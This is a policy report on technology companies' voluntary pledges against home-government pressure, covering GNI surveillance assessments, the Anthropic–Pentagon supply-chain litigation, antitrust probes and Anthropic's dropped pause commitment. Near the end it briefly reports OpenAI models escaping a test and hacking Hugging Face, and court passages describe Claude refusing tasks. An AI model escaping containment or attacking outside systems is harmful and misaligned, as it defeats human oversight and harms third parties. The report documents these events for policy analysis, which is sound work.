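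EFF's objection concerned secret national security orders, and later events supported it. An assessor can still find out how Google handled other demands that affect many users, such as a takedown request from Turkey or an ordinary warrant from an American police force.

On 30 October 2013, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. The companies said they had not known about it. A GNI assessor reviewing how they responded to government demands would not have discovered the copying, because the agencies did it without making a demand. Both companies then encrypted the links, which they could do without the government's permission.

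The second episode casts more doubt on the assessments. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for material that American intelligence officials wanted. According to the report, Yahoo's chief executive had decided to obey the government's order rather than fight it, and the company's security team discovered the software and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading.

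Earlier in 2016, GNI's Board had found Yahoo and four other companies compliant. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*, this meant only that the companies were making good-faith efforts and improving. The Board may have been right about Yahoo's policies in general, but if Yahoo's own security staff did not know about the software, an outside assessor had little chance of finding it.

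### What companies may publish

After the Snowden disclosures, companies wanted to show how few of their users the secret orders affected. Google and Microsoft asked the surveillance court in June 2013 for permission to publish totals, arguing that they had a First Amendment right to publish them. Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar requests in September.

The companies dropped these cases in January 2014 as part of a compromise with the Justice Department. They could publish the number of national security demands in bands of 1,000, or in bands of 250 if they combined the different types of demand. But they had to wait six months before publishing figures on surveillance court orders, and two years if an order was the first for a new service.

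The first reports covered the first half of 2013. Yahoo reported that orders for the content of communications had affected between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts, Microsoft reported 15,000 to 15,999, and Google reported 9,000 to 9,999. These were small fractions of their users, but the figures did not show how broad the orders were or whether a company had challenged any of them. A company with no orders and a company with 900 would both report "0–999".

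Congress wrote a version of the compromise into the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, which let companies report numbers in bands as narrow as 100 if they published less detail. The Global Network Initiative called the act "a critical first step". Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

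Litigation and lobbying gave the public something, but far less than the companies had asked for. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is still pressing for changes to the underlying surveillance law. Its *GNI Statement on the Reauthorization of Section 702* (2026) urged Congress in April to add legal limits, judicial oversight and protection against misuse.

Companies have disclosed more about less sensitive demands. Regular reports on government requests are now standard at large technology companies, but their detail varies, as *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026) describes.

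### The latest assessments

GNI's most recent completed round of assessments covered company conduct from October 2019 to October 2021. Assessors examined 11 companies, conducted 114 interviews and reviewed 88 cases. They also read thousands of pages of documents, and much of the information they compiled was confidential, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). The Board found that all 11 companies were making good-faith efforts.

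Across the four completed rounds, the Board has made 30 such decisions, and every one was favourable. This could mean GNI attracts companies that already take users' rights seriously, or that companies improve because they know an assessor is coming. It could also mean the standard is very easy to meet. The results don't show which explanation is right, and they don't help users choose between members.

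The recommendations are more useful than the verdicts. The fifth round began with staggered assessments, and six companies completed theirs in 2025: Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes the advice to the three newcomers. Assessors praised Zoom's handling of government requests but recommended that it set up a human rights team under a senior manager. MTN, an African telecoms operator, needed a simpler handbook for non-expert local staff. Wikimedia needed standard written procedures so that it would respond consistently to demands from different countries. These changes could help a company resist an improper demand, but they concern procedure and do not show outsiders what the company did with a secret order.

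GNI also can't publicly report exactly what American secrecy law kept from the assessors. The law allows companies to publish the number of secret orders only in bands, so a company couldn't disclose exactly how many it had withheld. In the 2021/22 round, GNI required each assessor to state whether they had received enough information. This is a sensible safeguard when a company refuses to open a file, because the assessor will know the file exists, but it works less well when the assessor doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

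### European telecoms companies

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began with American internet companies, but seven telecoms operators and equipment makers joined in March 2017, including Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone and Nokia. GNI's *2018/2019 Company Assessments* shows that the seven made up most of the 11 companies assessed in the next round.

A telecom operator is more exposed to a host government than a search engine is. It needs a licence, owns masts and cables in the country, and employs local staff whom the police can arrest. A government can order it to shut down the network, and some governments require a direct connection that lets them listen without sending the company a demand. Vodafone reported in 2014 that governments had such connections in a small number of the countries where it operated. An assessor can confirm that a connection exists if the law permits the company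 to say so, but cannot count how often the government uses it, because the company receives no demands.

Operators also disclose less. Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores companies on their published policies, found that only three of 12 large operators (MTN, Telefónica and Telenor) disclosed how many shutdown demands they had received. GNI has assessed all three, but companies willing to publish such figures may also be more willing to join.

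Orange, Telenor and Telia also differ in their relationship with their home governments. The French, Norwegian and Swedish states own large stakes in them, so the government that might demand data is also a major shareholder. European governments have also made parts of the pledge compulsory. A 2017 French law, for example, requires Orange to assess the human rights risks of its business, and GNI considered that law's requirements when it assessed the company.

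The best-known conflicts between members and governments have been outside the members' home countries. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military ordered operators to cut internet access and pressed Telenor to activate interception equipment. Telenor sold its business there in March 2022, although activists objected that the new owners would obtain its customers' data. Leaving was costly, but it gave Telenor a way to avoid the demand. Google could not realistically leave the United States to avoid a surveillance order, and Telenor would have the same difficulty in Norway.

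European companies also face secrecy laws at home. In Britain, it is a crime for an operator such as BT or Vodafone to reveal an interception warrant without authorisation. EFF's objection to the assessment of American companies therefore applies to them too.

### What an assessor cannot verify

GNI gives users some protection from a member's own government. Member companies commit to procedures that make them less likely to hand over data without questioning the demand, and GNI's assessors can check that those procedures exist and work for ordinary demands. GNI can't stop a lawful order that the courts uphold, or verify how a company responded to an order that the home government forbids the company to disclose.

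| How the government gets the data | Does the company know? | Can it show an assessor? | What can the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand, from any country | Yes | Usually | Totals and often examples |
| Secret US national security order | A few employees do | Not without permission | Broad ranges, after a delay |
| Covert interception with no demand | No | It has nothing to show | Only what leaks or the government declassifies |

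Even an assessor whom the company neither chose nor paid could not see a classified order unless the government allowed it, for instance by giving assessors security clearance and letting companies show them the orders. The assessor could then report, without describing any of the orders, whether the company had examined and challenged them properly. But a home government that disliked the pledge could refuse clearance or withdraw it.

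Official oversight has the same weakness. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency whose members have security clearance, has examined Section 702 in detail, but it reviews the government's conduct, not the companies'. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, which left it without a quorum.

AI developers have so far published their safety frameworks without this kind of restriction. But the Seoul commitments allow them to withhold some details from the public and share them with their home governments. If a government classified the results of a dangerous-capability test, an independent assessor could read the developer's framework and interview its safety staff and still not be able to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

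## What can a home government do to a company that goes further than it will?

A home government that dislikes a company's safety promise rarely has a law against it, so it has to use powers meant for other purposes. It can stop buying from the company, investigate a joint pledge as an illegal agreement between competitors, or warn that following a foreign standard may break domestic law. The US government has done all three since 2019, and in most cases the pressure began well before any court ruled on whether it was legal.

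### Exclusion from government contracts

In 2026 the US government used its power as a customer against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This is a comparison case because Anthropic was defending limits in its contracts with the American military, not an international pledge.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI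 system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to select targets alone, given the harm a mistake could do. It was worried about surveillance because AI can combine information about Americans in ways that existing statutes do not address, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have met that concern.

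In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move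 to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are a litigant's own forecasts, and an injunction on 26 March blocked some of the measures before anyone could test the forecasts.

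#### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced a deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said the contract protected against both uses that worried Anthropic. The weapons clause barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limit by changing them later. After public criticism, OpenAI added language against intentional surveillance of Americans.

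Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked. OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic had lost, and the two companies' positions were closer than his remark suggests. They differed mainly on who set the standard. OpenAI relied largely on existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted its own limits because it thought existing law was inadequate.

Having other suppliers made it much easier for the government to exclude Anthropic. It also meant that Anthropic's refusal could not by itself prevent the government from using AI in ways the company objected to.

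#### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the newer of the two procurement laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
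| What might they do? | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Which court ruled? | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect now | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing before acting, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a likely saboteur. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three measures under review. Two days after writing the memo, when the government had already formally described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

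Lin also set aside Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but she objected to punishing a supplier it had decided not to use.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a risk covered by the 2018 law. He relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models: "On more than one occasion, these restrictions have stopped Claude from performing tasks". He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

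The majority did not require hostile intent. The definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on an AI news blog. Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off a model once the military had it. The majority answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

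Lin's findings weaken the factual basis for this reasoning. The refused tasks that the government cited in her court involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the version built for national security work. The record did not show what an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use. There was therefore little evidence that Claude might fail during an operation. But the majority was deciding whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable under a broad statute, which is much easier to show than that a failure was likely.

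The differing definitions explain much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they don't explain the disagreement over free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because of "the company's refusal to assent to a contract term", which the Constitution does not protect in the same way. Hegseth's post of 27 February supports both views, because he demanded access for every lawful purpose and also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

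Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law pointed to different threats.

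On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. That prediction was based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

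While the designation stands, its effects may spread beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Matt Schruers, chief executive of a technology trade group, said that the Pentagon's actions and the court's order created substantial uncertainty for American businesses, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

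The majority's reasoning could also matter for international pledges. A developer that follows its Seoul commitments may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and some of those requests could come from its own government. If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, the Pentagon could treat such a refusal as a supply-chain risk, even if the company had openly announced that the model would refuse. The Pentagon could not legally stop the company from selling the same model to anyone else.

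### Compulsion and export controls

Using the Defense Production Act of 1950 would have gone further than exclusion. The act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. The government has not used it against Anthropic, and it is unclear whether it could force a developer to drop its terms of use, let alone retrain a model to remove a refusal. Congress had in mind something much closer to ordering a factory to deliver an existing product sooner.

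The government can also stop a company from supplying a model abroad. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut off access to both, as Masnick (2026) reported. The government was responding to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, rather than to a safety pledge. If anything, it was demanding more caution than the company had shown. But the episode showed how quickly export controls can work. Anthropic had to withdraw both models within days of launching them, whereas the procurement dispute has lasted most of a year.

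### Antitrust law

Companies that make a safety pledge together face a legal problem that a company acting alone does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four AI developers agreed not to release any model above a certain capability for six months, their customers would get fewer products and might pay more for the existing ones, as happens when a cartel restricts output, even if the developers were trying to prevent a disaster.

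Courts treat the plainest agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal without considering any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by giving buyers better information. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

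Safety alone is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that judges could not make an exception for industries where competition might be dangerous. Companies do better if they can show that a pledge improves competition or leaves each of them free to make its own decisions.

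The Seoul commitments largely meet that condition because each developer sets its own thresholds. A shared threshold or pause would be a stronger safety measure but legally riskier, as the refusal of an antitrust waiver for a joint AI slowdown has since shown.

Private companies can also bring antitrust cases and claim three times their losses. A small non-profit may be unable to afford to defend such a case, even if it would win. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which advertisers created in 2019 to keep their advertisements away from harmful content, closed in August 2024, days after X (formerly Twitter) sued over an alleged advertising boycott.

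#### Four carmakers and California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California's air regulator on greenhouse gas emissions from cars. The Trump administration was planning to freeze national standards at their 2020 level, but the four companies promised to cut the average emissions of their new cars by 3.7 per cent a year from model year 2022 to 2026. The promise covered cars they sold anywhere in the United States. It was a compromise, since the Obama administration's rules had required cuts of nearly 5 per cent a year.

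It is a comparison case because the companies made the promise to an American state. Only Ford was going further than its home government, because the United States is a host country for the German and Japanese companies.

On 21 August Trump attacked the carmakers on Twitter. A week later the Justice Department's antitrust division wrote to all four to ask whether they had broken competition law. In September lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department told California that the deal appeared unlawful, and the administration revoked the state's authority to set its own greenhouse gas standards for cars.

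The inquiry had some basis. Four competitors had settled on the same level of a costly feature, above what federal law was going to require, and could expect to pass some of the cost to buyers. If they had agreed to this among themselves, they might have been in legal trouble. But they were negotiating with a regulator, and the law gives companies some protection when they petition a government or follow a state's policy. They also remained free to compete on price, design and how they reduced emissions.

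Makan Delrahim, who ran the antitrust division, argued that good intentions do not excuse collusion and denied that politics was involved. The division closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. That June, John Elias, a career lawyer there, told a House committee that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after the president's tweets. The timing supports his account, although it doesn't prove that the legal question was a pretext.

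The inquiry did not end the deal, and in August 2020 the four companies and Volvo signed binding agreements with California. Each company signed separately, which made the arrangement look less like a pact between competitors. But the pressure may have kept other companies out. *The New York Times* had reported in August 2019 that Mercedes-Benz was preparing to join, but the company never did, and General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler took the administration's side in court that autumn.

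A similar inquiry ended very differently. Truck makers had promised California in 2023 that they would meet its emissions rules even if the state lost its legal authority to impose them. The FTC investigated, and in August 2025 it closed the case after four manufacturers and their trade association promised not to enforce the agreement or make another like it. California then sued the manufacturers for breaking the agreement.

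The truck makers had wanted to drop their pledge. Congress had already voted to block the California rules behind it, and the truck makers had sued the state the day before the FTC's announcement. The carmakers still wanted to keep theirs, partly because it gave them predictable standards for several years. An antitrust inquiry seems most effective against companies that already regret a pledge, because it gives them a respectable reason to abandon it.

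#### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the support of the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, set interim targets for 2030 or earlier, and report their progress each year. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members.

Its American critics saw it as a plan to deny loans to oil and coal companies. In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee investigated climate alliances as possible cartels. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. The suit showed the banks that they could be sued too.

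Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December 2024, and the other five had followed by 7 January 2025. President Biden was still in office, and the pressure came from states, members of Congress and the expectation that the next president would be less friendly. A few small American banks, such as Amalgamated, stayed. Their membership became a strict case of going further than their home government later that month, when Trump took office and ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

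If attacks by a bank's own government caused the exits, banks elsewhere should have stayed. Many of them left.

| Home country | Had the national government attacked the alliance? | Large banks that left | Large banks that stayed until it suspended work in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not before the exits, but states and House Republicans had | The six largest, by 7 January 2025 | None |
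| Canada | No | The six largest, January 2025 | None |
| Japan | No | The three largest, March 2025 | None of the three largest |
| Australia | No | Macquarie, February 2025 | The four largest retail banks |
| Britain | No | HSBC and Barclays, July and August 2025 | Lloyds, NatWest, Standard Chartered |
| Switzerland | No | UBS, August 2025 | No comparable bank |
| France, Germany and Spain | No | None of the largest | BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank, Santander |

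A bank's home government clearly did not have to be hostile for the bank to leave. American pressure could still have been the cause, because several of the foreign banks that left have large businesses in the United States, where Texas and other states can bar a bank from selling their bonds. The contrasts within Britain and Australia fit this explanation well. HSBC, Barclays and Macquarie all have large American operations, while Lloyds, NatWest and Australia's big retail banks earn most of their money closer to home.

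Deutsche Bank and Santander are exceptions, since both stayed despite having significant American businesses. European investors and regulators may have expected more of them on climate, so they had more to lose by leaving.

Other causes mattered too. Canada had tightened its law on misleading environmental claims in June 2024, which made public climate promises riskier there. The alliance became less useful as it shrank, and Barclays attributed its exit partly to the departure of most other global banks. The alliance's rules are a less likely reason for the later exits, because HSBC, Barclays and UBS all left after members voted in April 2025 to stop requiring targets aligned with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

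Most plausibly, American political pressure started the exits, and the loss of the largest members led others to leave. The evidence can't separate the effect of that pressure from that of a general decline in enthusiasm for climate finance, since both intensified after the 2024 election.

The remaining members voted in October 2025 to end the alliance as a membership body. It closed immediately, but its guidance remains available to any bank. No court had found that the alliance broke antitrust law, and it would have had a good defence because each bank set its own targets and chose its own clients. Meanwhile, Texas's attorney general had been reviewing whether some of the banks could continue to underwrite public bonds, and he ended reviews of banks after they left the alliance. A bank may prefer to avoid years of document requests even if it would eventually win in court.

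### Measures against following foreign standards

A government can also object to the foreign rules a company follows. The US opposed the EU's AI code mostly by putting diplomatic pressure on European officials, but two other measures target companies directly. Both concern compliance with foreign law more than voluntary promises, so they are comparison cases.

#### The FTC's letter

On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Signal and X. He warned that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them at the request of a foreign government could violate the US ban on unfair or deceptive practices. He cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content, and Britain's Online Safety Act and Investigatory Powers Act.

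Ferguson's argument about deception is fairly conventional. If an app advertises end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, and then secretly weakens it for a foreign government, users have reason to complain. His argument about censorship is harder to sustain. A platform that removes lawful posts may annoy its users, but the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that choosing which posts to show is protected speech. An American agency that punished a company for those choices would face a serious constitutional challenge.

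The part of the letter closest to voluntary pledges is Ferguson's concern that companies might find it simpler to apply one policy everywhere, extending foreign rules to Americans even where no foreign law required this. Similarly, the companies in the Christchurch Call did not limit their promise on removals to particular countries. Under Ferguson's theory, a company that extended such a removal policy to Americans to satisfy foreign governments might have to defend it at home.

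The letter has no legal force by itself. To act on it, the FTC would have to bring a case and persuade a court, and it doesn't appear to have done so on the censorship theory. The letter is still a warning, and the agency that sent it is now also investigating AI developers.

#### The PROTECT USA Act

Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced the PROTECT USA Act in March 2025. It would forbid certain American companies to comply with foreign "sustainability due diligence" rules, above all an EU directive that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The ban would cover companies the bill defines as integral to the national interest, including federal contractors, manufacturers, and producers of energy and raw materials. A company that broke the ban could face a penalty of up to $1 million and lose access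 to federal contracts for up to three years. The president could grant exemptions.

The PROTECT USA Act has a precedent in American law, which since 1977 has forbidden companies to take part in foreign boycotts that the government does not support, mainly the Arab League's boycott of Israel. A company can comply with that law by declining to sign a boycott clause. The PROTECT USA Act would be harder to apply, because many companies already check their suppliers for forced labour or pollution for their own reasons. A prosecutor would have to establish whether a company made an inspection for those reasons or to comply with foreign regulation.

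The bill will lapse if lawmakers do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The administration has had more success by negotiating with Brussels. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU promised to make sure the directive did not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. That December, its negotiators agreed to limit the directive to much larger companies and delay it until 2029. US pressure was not the only reason, because European businesses had also lobbied hard for these changes.

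### Should elected officials decide?

The government's first argument in the Anthropic dispute is about accountability. Trump said that no company would "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. If a company can use its own ethical rules to decide what the armed forces can do, a small group of private people holds a public power.

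Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, made a second, practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over its lawful military uses. He also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Katsas made a similar point in a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), describing "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in an operation.

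A government may want to keep a capability, or give it up in a treaty in return for something. If its leading companies have already promised other countries that they will not build it, the government has less to bargain with. The government may also have rejected a pledge after weighing costs that the companies did not have to consider. In the carmakers' case, drivers in Texas, who had no vote in California, would pay for standards that the companies had negotiated with California's regulator.

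Anthropic's supporters reply that refusing to sell something is not a veto, because the Pentagon could buy from another company, and did. Anthropic acknowledged that the military makes military decisions and offered to help with the transition. Its supporters think the government was entitled to end the contract but not to tell thousands of other businesses to stop dealing with Anthropic.

This reply is strong only as long as alternatives exist. If only one company made a capable enough model, its refusal would determine what the military could do. The same would be true if all the leading developers signed a pledge with identical limits. A more effective pledge would therefore do more to prevent the harm, but it would also raise a more serious question of democratic authority.

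Another reply is that Congress is elected too, and no statute required AI companies to accept "any lawful use" terms. Hegseth imposed that requirement by memo and enforced it with laws that Congress had written to protect government systems from compromise. Congress could debate and pass a law forbidding suppliers to set safety limits, and companies could challenge it in court. An executive that improvises a punishment has a weaker claim to speak for the voters. The D.C. Circuit's answer is that Congress did authorise this in 2018, in words broad enough to cover it.

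Anthropic's argument on surveillance is open to the same objection. If existing law does not protect Americans from AI surveillance, the democratic remedy is for Congress to change the law. A company that sets the limit itself fills the gap with its own judgement. But declining to take part while the law catches up is more modest than imposing a rule on others. The limit does not bind other suppliers or prevent Congress from legislating.

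The argument from authority is most persuasive when the government is buying a product for its own use and has to rely on it in an emergency. It is weaker against Ford, which was promising to exceed a legal minimum, and weaker still against a bank deciding which loans to make. People are generally free to be more careful than the law requires. A government that wants to remove that freedom should have to explain what harm the extra caution does and to whom.

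## What happened when AI companies called for a slowdown the president rejected?

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, the company dropped its commitment to pause work on a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities. The commitment had been part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, until version 3.0 removed it. Less than seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, and President Trump refused to support the idea.

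### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy relied on if-then rules. For example, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. It publicly promised not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes that wording and compares the old and new versions of the policy.

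| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | A commitment by the company | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Effect of competitors | Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if others lacked similar ones | Anthropic will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead |
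| Public reporting | Test results and safeguards for each model | Also an overall risk assessment every three to six months |

Anthropic's old promise already had an exception in a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy made it much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if that happened.

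Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high. Second, politics in Washington had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Third, no company could meet some of the future requirements alone. Meeting the strictest standard for protecting model weights, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies.

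Competition connects these reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some said it had let people believe the promise was binding. Others argued that the old commitment had been stronger than Anthropic now suggested. Williams and Freund were also troubled at first, because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think an open change was better than a promise the company would not keep, or an exception it would use while playing down the danger.

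The critics have the better argument about what Anthropic's promise to pause was worth. A pause matters most when it is a heavy burden on the company, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment because it expected the later stages to be too great a burden to carry alone. In 2024, the policy mentioned only in a footnote that competitors' behaviour could release the company from the commitment. The defence is right that Anthropic changed its policy openly, and there is no evidence here that it had first trained a model the old rules forbade.

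The policy became a strict case of a company committing to safety measures its home government declined to endorse in 2025, when the new administration turned against an approach that put severe risks first. Anthropic's explanation suggests that a pledge becomes harder to keep when the home government will not impose similar duties on competitors. But the company had an interest in blaming circumstances, and American rules would not have bound its Chinese competitors. Williams and Freund also pointed out that a company should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work.

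### From the Hugging Face attack to the September essay

In June, Anthropic publicly proposed "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading developers would all have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

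The idea of a slowdown gained support in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to "pace" their work to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

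More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, interprets "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given country or group of countries build AI above a specified level. The signatories were therefore not asking for an immediate halt. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the criticisms that quickly followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves.

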